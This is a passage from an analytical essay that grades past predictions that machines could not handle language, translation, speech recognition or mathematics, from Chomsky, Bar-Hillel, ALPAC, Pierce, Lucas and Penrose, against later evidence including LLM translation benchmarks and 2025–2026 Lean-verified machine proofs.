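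The essay reproduced a conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but reported no attempt to try this sentence. Other people tried it at once. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT seemed to interpret it correctly from context. In *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"*, a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, a user posted ChatGPT's answer that John's stubbornness makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him. These are two informal trials of one sentence, and ChatGPT's training text may have included the sentence along with a linguist's comments on it. Still, Chomsky and colleagues had chosen the example, and ChatGPT did not make the mistake in either trial.

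ChatGPT did worse on some other examples. In *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024), people and ChatGPT read a sentence about a man, a soldier and a thief, with nested clauses like those in Chomsky's 1957 argument. Almost all the people could say what each of the three had done. ChatGPT gave one correct answer and called the sentence ungrammatical. In *Can Chat GPT solve a Linguistics Exam?* (2023), it wrongly analysed the phrase "give a doughnut" as an object. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) describes its imitations of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which copied the order of adjectives, noun, verb and adverb but not the contradiction between the first two words. One of them was "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly", but a thing can be both blue and glittery.

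These failures support the essay's claims about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. They can't show that the defects are ineradicable, because that claim covers every later program of the kind.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues also made a testable claim, that these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language has rules that no human language uses and that people supposedly can't acquire. A typical one would mark a verb by counting words in the sentence, whereas real languages rely on how words group into phrases.

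Evidence about people is limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a 1993 experiment with Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. Researchers taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, a language they had invented with impossible rules. Neither Christopher nor the comparison groups learned the rules that ignored sentence structure.

The essay's claim about machines rested on even less evidence. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues found in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) that Chomsky and others who had made the claim cited a single experiment, by Mitchell and Bowers in 2020, on an older type of neural network. So Kallini's team ran its own experiment, creating each impossible language by altering English text with a fixed procedure. They trained five copies of the small version of GPT-2, an early LLM, from scratch on each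 language and tested them on 10,000 sentences.

Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. Each family of altered languages had a control version close to ordinary English.

| Language | How it differs from English | Result |
|---|---|---|
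| Random shuffle | Each sentence has its own random word order | Highest perplexity of all |
| Fixed shuffle | All sentences of the same length share one arbitrary order | Next highest |
| Local shuffle | Tokens change places within blocks of 3, 5 or 10 | Lower, and close to English with blocks of 3 |
| Even-odd | Every second token comes first, then the rest | Close to English |
| Reversal | All or part of the sentence runs backwards | Fairly close to its control |
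| Counting | The verb's ending comes four words or tokens after the verb | Only slightly worse than its control |

The control had the lowest perplexity in every family. The counting languages came close to it, so Kallini and colleagues examined them separately. In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", English puts the ending "-s" on the verb, while the counting rule puts it after "bookshelf". They measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the ending where it belongs. The models gave the ending a higher probability when it belonged next to the verb, but they also learned the counting rule.

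*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of results. It argues that the hard languages were hard only because they were more complex or more random, and that GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English. If people can't learn those languages and a model can, the model does not learn as people do. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) addresses the choice of languages by altering English only with rules based on rigid linear position, which Chomsky's theory of syntax excludes.

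GPT-2 did not learn the languages with "equal facility", but the large differences come from shuffled text, which any learner would find hard because it contains so little pattern. Chomsky and colleagues were nearly right about the counting rules, which linguists have more reason to care about. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help to predict each other stand close together. People may share this preference, but it falls far short of a universal grammar.

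The experiment is also relevant to how much language a learner needs. Kallini and colleagues trained every model on text from BabyLM, a dataset designed to be closer in size to the language a child receives. To test whether a model had learned agreement, they replaced part of its internal activity for a singular subject with the activity for a plural one and checked whether the predicted ending changed to match. In the control language, the ending changed correctly nearly 100% of the time after about 1,500 training steps. So a small network with no built-in grammar can learn at least this rule from a modest amount of text.

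Agreement is an easy case, because almost every page of English illustrates it. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus relies on constructions that children supposedly never hear. Pereira, citing the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, replies that those constructions occur with significant frequency. He adds that children can see and handle what people are talking about, which gives them clues that a text-only model lacks.

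### Competent output and explanation

The prediction that statistical learning would not yield competent language no longer holds. Chatbots write grammatical English on almost any subject and produce sentences nobody has written before, and Chomsky and colleagues did not deny that the output looks human. No result about "impossible" languages, those humans cannot learn, could reverse this assessment, since a program that could learn them might still write perfect English.

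Linguists are still arguing about whether LLMs explain anything about human language, which is a separate question from whether they can produce it. Chomsky and colleagues argue that a theory of gravity explains why an apple falls and what would have happened without gravity, while a machine learning system only describes and predicts. A chatbot can write a sentence about gravity, so the objection must be about how it arrives at the sentence. Kallini and colleagues answer that LLMs are a useful comparison because they start without strong assumptions about language and still acquire complex grammar, so anyone who says that a learner must be born with such assumptions has to take them into account.

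The claim that LLMs "explain nothing" cannot be tested as worded, because the two sides disagree about what an explanation is. The narrower claim that LLMs learn language as people do can be tested, and so far the evidence is mostly against it. Much better evidence for it would be a model that learned English from the amount of speech a child hears, then failed to learn the kind of rule that Christopher could not learn. GPT-2, by contrast, learned its counting rules only a little less well than the natural one.

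## Predictions that automatic translation and speech recognition were unattainable, 1960 to 1969

In June 1952 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He organised the field's first conference that month at MIT. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time and the work cost about three million dollars a year. Many of these researchers expected a working system soon.

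Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, told machine translation researchers to give up their main aim of fully automatic, high-quality translation. By this he meant translation as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editing. He said he had almost a complete proof that it was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

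### The box in the pen

The proof is an appendix to that survey. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) tells a four-sentence story about a child called John who finds his toy box. One of the sentences is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a child's play enclosure, and most languages have different words for the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to tell that this pen is a playpen, although any reader with enough English does so automatically.

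Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel dealt with this idea first, replying that it works only for intelligent readers. The story never mentions size, so readers choose the playpen because they already know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Noticing which words occur nearby is not enough either. A program that translates "pen" as the French *plume* whenever it finds "inkstand" in the sentence will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

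Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could put the missing knowledge into the machine. He replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer them when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to do so when a person would.

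This is the weakest step in the argument. The example of the chairs shows that the encyclopedia can't be a finite list, but Bar-Hillel had just said that people don't carry such a list either. The argument then shows only that nobody in 1960 knew how to build the machine, which does not justify the word "imaginable". Macklovitch (1995) says more exactly that the machine must know the usual sizes of pens and be able to reason about those sizes when one object is inside another.

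Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, anyone who promises human quality must employ a person to correct the output. That doesn't follow from the standard he set in his survey, where he noted that qualified translators make mistakes too and said he was comparing "averages only". A machine that made fewer mistakes elsewhere could fail on every sentence like the one about the pen and still match the average translator.

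Bar-Hillel also warned against what other researchers had called the "80% fallacy". The possible translations of the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence can combine into tens of thousands of English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 versions (3⁴) remain, and the job looks almost finished. He thought the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

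### A stronger forecast in 1962

In *The Future of Machine Translation*, an article for the *Times Literary Supplement*, Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A physicist can usually tell from background knowledge whether "slow" also applies to the protons, and Bar-Hillel held that computers could not conceivably have any counterpart of that knowledge. He did not extend the forecast to literary translation, which he said he wasn't qualified to discuss.

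In the article, Bar-Hillel also complained of speculations that gave the field "a science-fictional and sometimes lunatic fringe". He counted using learning machines for translation among the better ones, but still called it premature. He had been more open to the idea nine years earlier. Bar-Hillel (1953) thought fully automatic translation was out of the question in the near future, but said it would take storage for trillions of bits, programs that greatly improved by learning, or some combination of the two. In another essay, which Nirenburg (1995) quotes, he wrote that the machines of the day had no "semantic organ" but that the situation "might change in the not too distant future".

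### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which funded most American research on machine translation. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as turning a source text into a useful target text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anyone doing so usefully.

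The report printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Another had "cages of different fabrics" where the article meant cells of different tissues, because the Russian words for cell and tissue also mean cage and fabric. Bar-Hillel had described ambiguities of this kind. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

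After editing, the Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, more than the $33 it cost to have human translators do the work on contract. Unedited output cost less to produce but took longer to read. In 1962 Bar-Hillel assumed that a machine would save two hours of a translator's time on a page and take each reader six extra minutes, so it would waste time overall if more than 20 people read the page. ALPAC, using its own cost estimates, also put the break-even point at 20 readers. There was also no shortage of human translators.

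ALPAC thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would achieve machine translation quickly, but did not say that it was impossible. The committee printed the opinion of Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but only once machines could "understand" what they were translating. The committee also recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science.

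Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public that the field was hopeless. A news article in *Science* by Nelson (1967) said the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But Hutchins also thinks that people exaggerate its effect. Georgetown University's project, which the report singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963, and the University of Texas continued its work until 1975. The *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1971), with help from 20 consultants, was still examining whether the goal Bar-Hillel had called impossible was a legitimate aim for research. Research also continued in Europe and Japan. Because the report helped to end American funding, slow American progress in the years that followed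 is poor evidence that its pessimism was right.

### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

In 1969 Pierce questioned the prospects for speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" Bell Laboratories had built a machine in the 1950s that recognised digits spoken by one person with 97% accuracy, but Pierce doubted that such methods would ever extend to ordinary speech. Furui (2015), in a Japanese article of the same title, retells Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train, which a native English speaker can follow but a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that people hear only a little of what others say and guess the rest from a general sense of the conversation. He therefore considered a "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, "simply impossible unless the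 typewriter has an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable" to a native speaker's.

John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, drafted a point-by-point reply.

| Pierce's argument | McCarthy's draft reply |
|---|---|
| Keyboards, cards and tapes serve well enough for talking to computers | Most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type |
| Listeners rely on the gist, because the sounds alone do not identify the words | Often true, but nobody yet knows how much a program could transcribe from sound and syntax alone, and a program that takes commands can know which commands make sense |
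| The researchers mostly behave like "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" | Most of them are seriously learning about speech, and about how to write programs that work in very complex circumstances |
| The results of the experiments are often obscure | Regrettably true, because computer science is a young experimental field |
| Getting 95% of words right, with small vocabularies and few speakers, has no sound economic use | A program can now do this for 100 words in real time, which is not good enough, but limited uses may pay within a few years |

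McCarthy conceded the most important point, that typing what someone said in standard English often requires understanding, and disputed only how far a program could get without it. He also wrote angrily that Pierce's committee had done "a hatchet job" on translation research, that Pierce had shut down the speech recognition work at his own laboratory, and that Pierce's letter was really addressed to funders. Furui confirms that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research because of the view in Pierce's letter. The work resumed a few years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

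Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned from experience in the 1950s, disputed Pierce's condition. In *The Case for the Voice Typewriter*, Samuel (1973) argued that understanding speech is much harder than transcribing it. If so, a machine might be able to transcribe speech long before it could understand it.

### Where the background knowledge came from

Speech recognisers went Samuel's way first. In the 1970s, according to Furui, they compared each sound with stored examples. In the 1980s researchers turned to statistics, and their programs looked for the sequence of words that makes this product largest:

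P(sound | words) × P(words).

The first factor measures how well the recording fits the words. It came from a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. The model learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given audio measurement. The second factor measures how likely people are to use those words in that order, regardless of the recording. It came from counts of short word sequences, the kind of statistic that Chomsky thought gave no insight into grammar.

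Suppose a recording could be either "recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach", and the sound fits the second phrase twice as well. If word counts make "recognize speech" 1,000 times as probable before the sound is considered, combining the two ratios makes it 500 times as probable overall. Without any information about what a beach is, the program can use word counts to do some of the guessing that Pierce thought only a native speaker could do.

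Around 1990, researchers at IBM applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence that maximised P(French | English) × P(English), with probabilities learned from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. Bar-Hillel had warned against such methods, writing that a machine should never choose between meanings by frequency alone because its output would read smoothly while being wrong, "low quality in a misleading and soothing disguise". Fluent mistakes are still hard to spot, as he warned. But statistical translation improved as researchers gave it more text, and it replaced systems built on hand-written rules.

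Counts of short sequences could not determine which meaning of "pen" was intended, however, because a program that looks at three words at a time processes "in the pen" without the box. Neural networks removed this limit. In the type that most translation systems and LLMs now use, each word starts as a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly recalculates using the other words' lists and the word order. "Pen" therefore gets different numbers in "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen".

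Training makes those differences useful. A network that predicts the next word in a huge number of texts about toys, children and ink will make fewer mistakes if its weights reflect which things fit inside which. Nobody has to write the encyclopedia, because people have already stated or implied most of the relevant facts in text written for other purposes. The network also doesn't need a separate entry for every number of chairs, since it computes an answer when asked. It learns and is large, the two features on Bar-Hillel's 1953 list. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, had 175 billion weights, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

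### Claims of human parity

Speech recognition progressed more slowly than its supporters hoped. Furui began work at NTT in 1970, and about 20 years later someone asked him when machines would recognise speech as well as people. He asked for another 20 years. In 2015, 25 years after that answer, he admitted that useful systems were common but that none could yet be called as good as a person.

Skeptics of the 1990s pointed to the same gap. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson rejected his colleagues' view that steady improvement would close it, and called for a revolution in thinking. In *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, Price (1998) reported that even a little noise could make recognisers much worse. The large improvement came after 2010 with deep neural networks, which have many layers. Researchers at first added these networks to the existing statistical framework,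 so both Levinson and the colleagues he criticised could claim to have been partly right.

In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system transcribed recorded English telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. IBM researchers replied in 2017 that careful transcribers made fewer mistakes than Microsoft had measured, and later that year Microsoft said it had matched that lower error rate. The results are weak evidence of how well the systems would handle noisy rooms or unfamiliar accents.

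A similar dispute arose over translation in 2018, when Microsoft claimed that its system matched human translators on Chinese news translated into English. Microsoft's judges had rated sentences one at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed judges whole documents instead, and found a clearer preference for the human translations. Toral and colleagues noticed that some of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, which makes them easier to translate back.

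The field's main annual test, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), now avoids both problems. It uses recent texts by people writing in their own language, and judges see each passage in its context. Professional annotators mark the errors in each translation and score it, without relying on automatic measures. The organisers then group the translations by score, and include a professional agency's translation, the human reference, among them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report these results:

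| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs in the comparison with human references | 11 | 15 |
| Pairs in which the human reference was in the top group | 7 | 6 |
| Best system overall | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Hardest material | Speech | Speech |

So at least one machine outranked the professional translation in four language pairs in 2024 and in nine in 2025. The two years don't establish a trend, because the organisers changed the languages and chose harder texts in 2025. Some of the human references were also poor. Kocmi and colleagues say this of the 2024 Hindi reference, although the agency that supplied it insisted it was flawless. But Bar-Hillel's standard was an average qualified translator, and paid agency work reasonably approximates that.

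In *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, Dranch (2025) notes that LLMs also outscored systems built only for translation, such as Google Translate and DeepL, on every task. This is consistent with Bar-Hillel's view that wide reading helps a translator, though LLMs may also win simply because they are larger.

Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems of 2025 still struggled with unusual spelling and usage, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Speech was hard to translate, probably because the transcripts already contained mistakes. The organisers used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, and it sometimes added words nobody had spoken and almost never punctuated Japanese. For the Czech clips, human translators first corrected the transcript against the video. Literary texts came out as the easiest, but the test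 didn't show how well the systems translate difficult literature. The organisers had too little fiction to select the hardest passages, as they did for news, speech and social media, and their English source was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site.

Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that WMT's 2026 test adds translation from English into three more languages with little text to learn from (Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin) and gives the systems instructions on how to translate. WMT (2026) scheduled the conference for 28 and 29 October in Budapest.

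### Grading the forecasts

| Claim | Kind | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No imaginable program will tell which "pen" the story means (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Impossibility | Overtaken |
| A machine needs knowledge of the world to translate as well as a person (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Precondition | Standing |
| No machine can have such knowledge (Bar-Hillel, 1962) | Impossibility | Overtaken |
| Unaided machine translation will never approach a qualified translator's (Bar-Hillel, 1962) | Impossibility | Overtaken |
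| Useful machine translation is not in immediate prospect (ALPAC, 1966) | Dated, though loosely | Standing, for good |
| A general phonetic typewriter needs a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language (Pierce, 1969) | Precondition | Overtaken for clear conversation, standing for speech in all conditions |

Chatbots now interpret the story about John as people do, but this alone is weak evidence, because textbooks have reprinted the example with its answer for decades. The WMT results are better evidence, since the texts were new and no system could equal a professional across whole documents without resolving many ambiguities that depend on background knowledge. These results also refute the 1962 forecast. WMT did not test scientific papers, but Bar-Hillel had ruled out good machine translation of every kind he discussed, and a machine only has to come close to disprove "never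 approach."

ALPAC's forecast depends on the word "useful", which the committee did not define. Hutchins agrees that machine translation was poor at the time and that the committee was right to be skeptical. He also notes that two laboratories were already using Georgetown's system. If the scientists there found its translations useful, the committee's standard was too strict.

Pierce's condition has held up less well than Bar-Hillel's. The recognisers of 2016 and 2017 came close to the accuracy of human transcribers on telephone calls without anything like a native speaker's general intelligence, as Samuel had expected. Furui still thought Pierce's letter worth rereading, because people use their knowledge of the speaker, the room and the subject to predict what they will hear. A recogniser that matched native listeners on the noisy train without comparable knowledge would refute Pierce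 completely.

Bar-Hillel's precondition is unusually easy to test because he specified what the machine would have to know. One can ask a model separately whether a toy box would fit inside a fountain pen. A system that reliably translated sentences that depend on this knowledge but could not answer such questions would count against him. LLMs can do both, so their success does not count against his precondition. His mistake was to assume that people would have to supply the knowledge themselves. In 1962 he called the alternative, a machine that learns, premature. That was fair at the time, but it could not support a prediction that automatic translation would never be possible.

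## Predictions from Gödel's theorem that machines could not match mathematicians, from 1961

A year after Bar-Hillel said he had almost a complete proof that machines could not translate well, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed to have proved that no machine could do everything a mind can do. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that "minds cannot be explained as machines".

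Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further formulas from them, all exact enough for a machine to check every step. Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and is strong enough for the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, then it cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic.

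Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns statements about what a system can prove into statements about arithmetic. He then constructed a formula, G, equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If the system contained a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. So a consistent system contains no proof of G, and G is true. Adding G as an axiom only produces a larger system with an unprovable formula of its own. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

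### Lucas's argument

Lucas argued in four steps:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements of arithmetic it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a formula G that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
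4. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

The first step of Lucas's argument applies to a program that only derives theorems. An LLM also runs on definite rules, but it sometimes makes false statements, so its statements are not the theorems of a consistent system. Lucas allowed his machines to choose at random, but only among valid steps. He wrote that to the extent that a machine acted more randomly than that, it would not give "a convincing parody of intelligent behaviour". Chatbots choose at random among words that training has made likely, and many people find them convincing.

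The third step is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. A mathematician may have good grounds for trusting a few axioms, but nobody could check a program as complicated as a mind for consistency. Lucas replied that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must accept that it is consistent if minds are, and that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false, and Lucas himself mentioned that the common-sense idea of a set had turned out to be inconsistent.

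The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove any formula, including G, so Gödel's theorem would not separate people from such machines. Lucas answered that people are not willing to assert just anything. He considered their contradictions mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, which they withdraw when they notice them. This is a fair answer to Putnam, but it makes the argument about an ideal mathematician whose mistakes have all been removed.

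A third objection is that a programmer could tell the machine to apply Gödel's method to its own rules and add the resulting formula. Lucas replied that this creates a different machine, with a new Gödel formula that a mind can again see to be true. Even a machine that adds an endless series of such formulas must generate them by some finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to that rule too. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a person could triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas said that this was enough, because he was asking whether any single machine could be the same as a mind.

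But a second machine can also examine the first one from outside. Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs, has a logic strong enough to prove that elementary arithmetic is consistent, so a program that writes Lean can prove the G of elementary arithmetic. No consistent machine can prove the G of its own entire system, and Lucas did not show that a person could do so for whatever system describes that person.

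### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, called this the "bare" form:

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it never endorses a falsehood.
2. Anyone who knows that an algorithm is sound also knows that its formula G is true.
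3. The algorithm cannot establish G.
4. So mathematicians can know something that the algorithm cannot establish, and the supposition is false.

Mathematicians might still follow a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, a possibility Gödel could not rule out. Penrose thought this far-fetched. He argued that our ancestors faced no selection pressure for an algorithm that handles questions beyond standard set theory, and that engineers who built such an algorithm would know the procedures they had used. LLMs weaken the second argument, because their developers know the training procedure in detail but cannot tell from it whether every statement the finished network produces is true.

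In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose added a new argument, which does not require anyone to know in advance that the system is sound:

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use. Penrose abbreviates this as "I am F".
2. Then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. The Gödel formula of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
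4. But a mathematician has just derived that formula from the assumption "I am F". F′ contains the same methods and the same assumption, so it ought to be able to derive the formula too.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so F does not contain every human method of proof.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) found this argument more interesting than the first, but objected to the second step. He argued that a reasoner certain of its own soundness runs into contradiction whether or not it is a computer, so the contradiction in step 5 may have nothing to do with computation. Penrose answered that the contradiction arises only when the reasoner may make statements of every kind. He limited his argument to statements he called P-sentences, each of which says that a particular computation never halts. An imaginary system that asserted every true P-sentence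 and no others could trust itself without contradiction, but this does not show that human mathematicians are entitled to trust themselves.

Penrose's critics also pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, cited Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerned an ideal standard of proof that they can perceive. He accepted that it might "seem not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be entirely computational even though the ideal is not, but he could not see how they would then manage to approach that ideal. If actual mathematicians might be entirely computational, his argument does not establish that a computer cannot do their work.

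### What the arguments predict

Neither Lucas nor Penrose named a theorem that machines would fail to prove. Gödel's method yields a different formula for each machine, and mathematicians would have little reason to care about these formulas outside this argument. Lucas was not predicting that machines would be bad at mathematics. He called the question that defeats the machine "niggling", and he expected people to build machines capable of "outdoing the performances of human minds" in particular tasks.

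Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of mathematicians at proving theorems in practice. Nearly all the theorems that mathematicians publish follow from the standard axioms of set theory, so a machine that systematically derived every consequence of those axioms would eventually reach them. This would take impractically long, but Gödel's theorem places no limit on how quickly a machine can find proofs.

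Penrose made two practical forecasts. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with a fictional robot whose mathematical understanding is slightly ahead of humanity's. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could achieve the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" he had written for it. He also wrote that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". Both forecasts need the further premise that the insight by which people see the truth of G is also necessary for conversation and ordinary mathematics.

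The first forecast no longer holds for fluent conversation, which chatbots can now manage. The second cannot be tested as worded, because a more sensitive question might still expose a machine that has answered many others well. Penrose was partly attacking the idea of a machine that stores an answer to every possible question. He was right that this would be hopelessly inefficient, but LLMs do not work that way.

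The mathematician Alain Connes made a much clearer forecast in 2000, without relying on Gödel. The Clay Mathematics Institute had just offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Connes said people were wrong to think computers would overtake mathematics, and that these problems "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

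### Machine proofs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental LLM had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and the result surprised traders on prediction markets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. OpenAI ran the test itself, though three former medallists graded the proofs. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed Prover wrote proofs that a computer could check, and Lean's published history lists them as winning gold and silver respectively.

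Claims about unsolved problems need more care than claims about olympiad problems, which have known answers. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing research, which the keeper of a website of Erdős problems had missed.

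In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. Developers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But the kernel checks only the theorem someone has typed in, so people have to judge whether it is the one they wanted.

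The best-confirmed result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that implies the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's model, Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional written proof. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

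Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. On 25 November, a group that included Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. Rubinstein used Anthropic's coding agent to run his first check, but the kernels are conventional programs.

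OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows why the wording of a theorem matters. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved existence. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the five physicists who reviewed the proof, report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish this. They wrote stronger tests, which it passed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the official problem does not accept this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Lean cannot settle this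 disagreement because it concerns what the official problem requires.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem.

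The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October are mainly company claims. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some have Lean proofs, but OpenAI says others may contain errors, and its advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed them. The manuscripts include a weaker result about the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said it would have earned a human an "instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for mathematicians under 40, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

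### What the proofs refute

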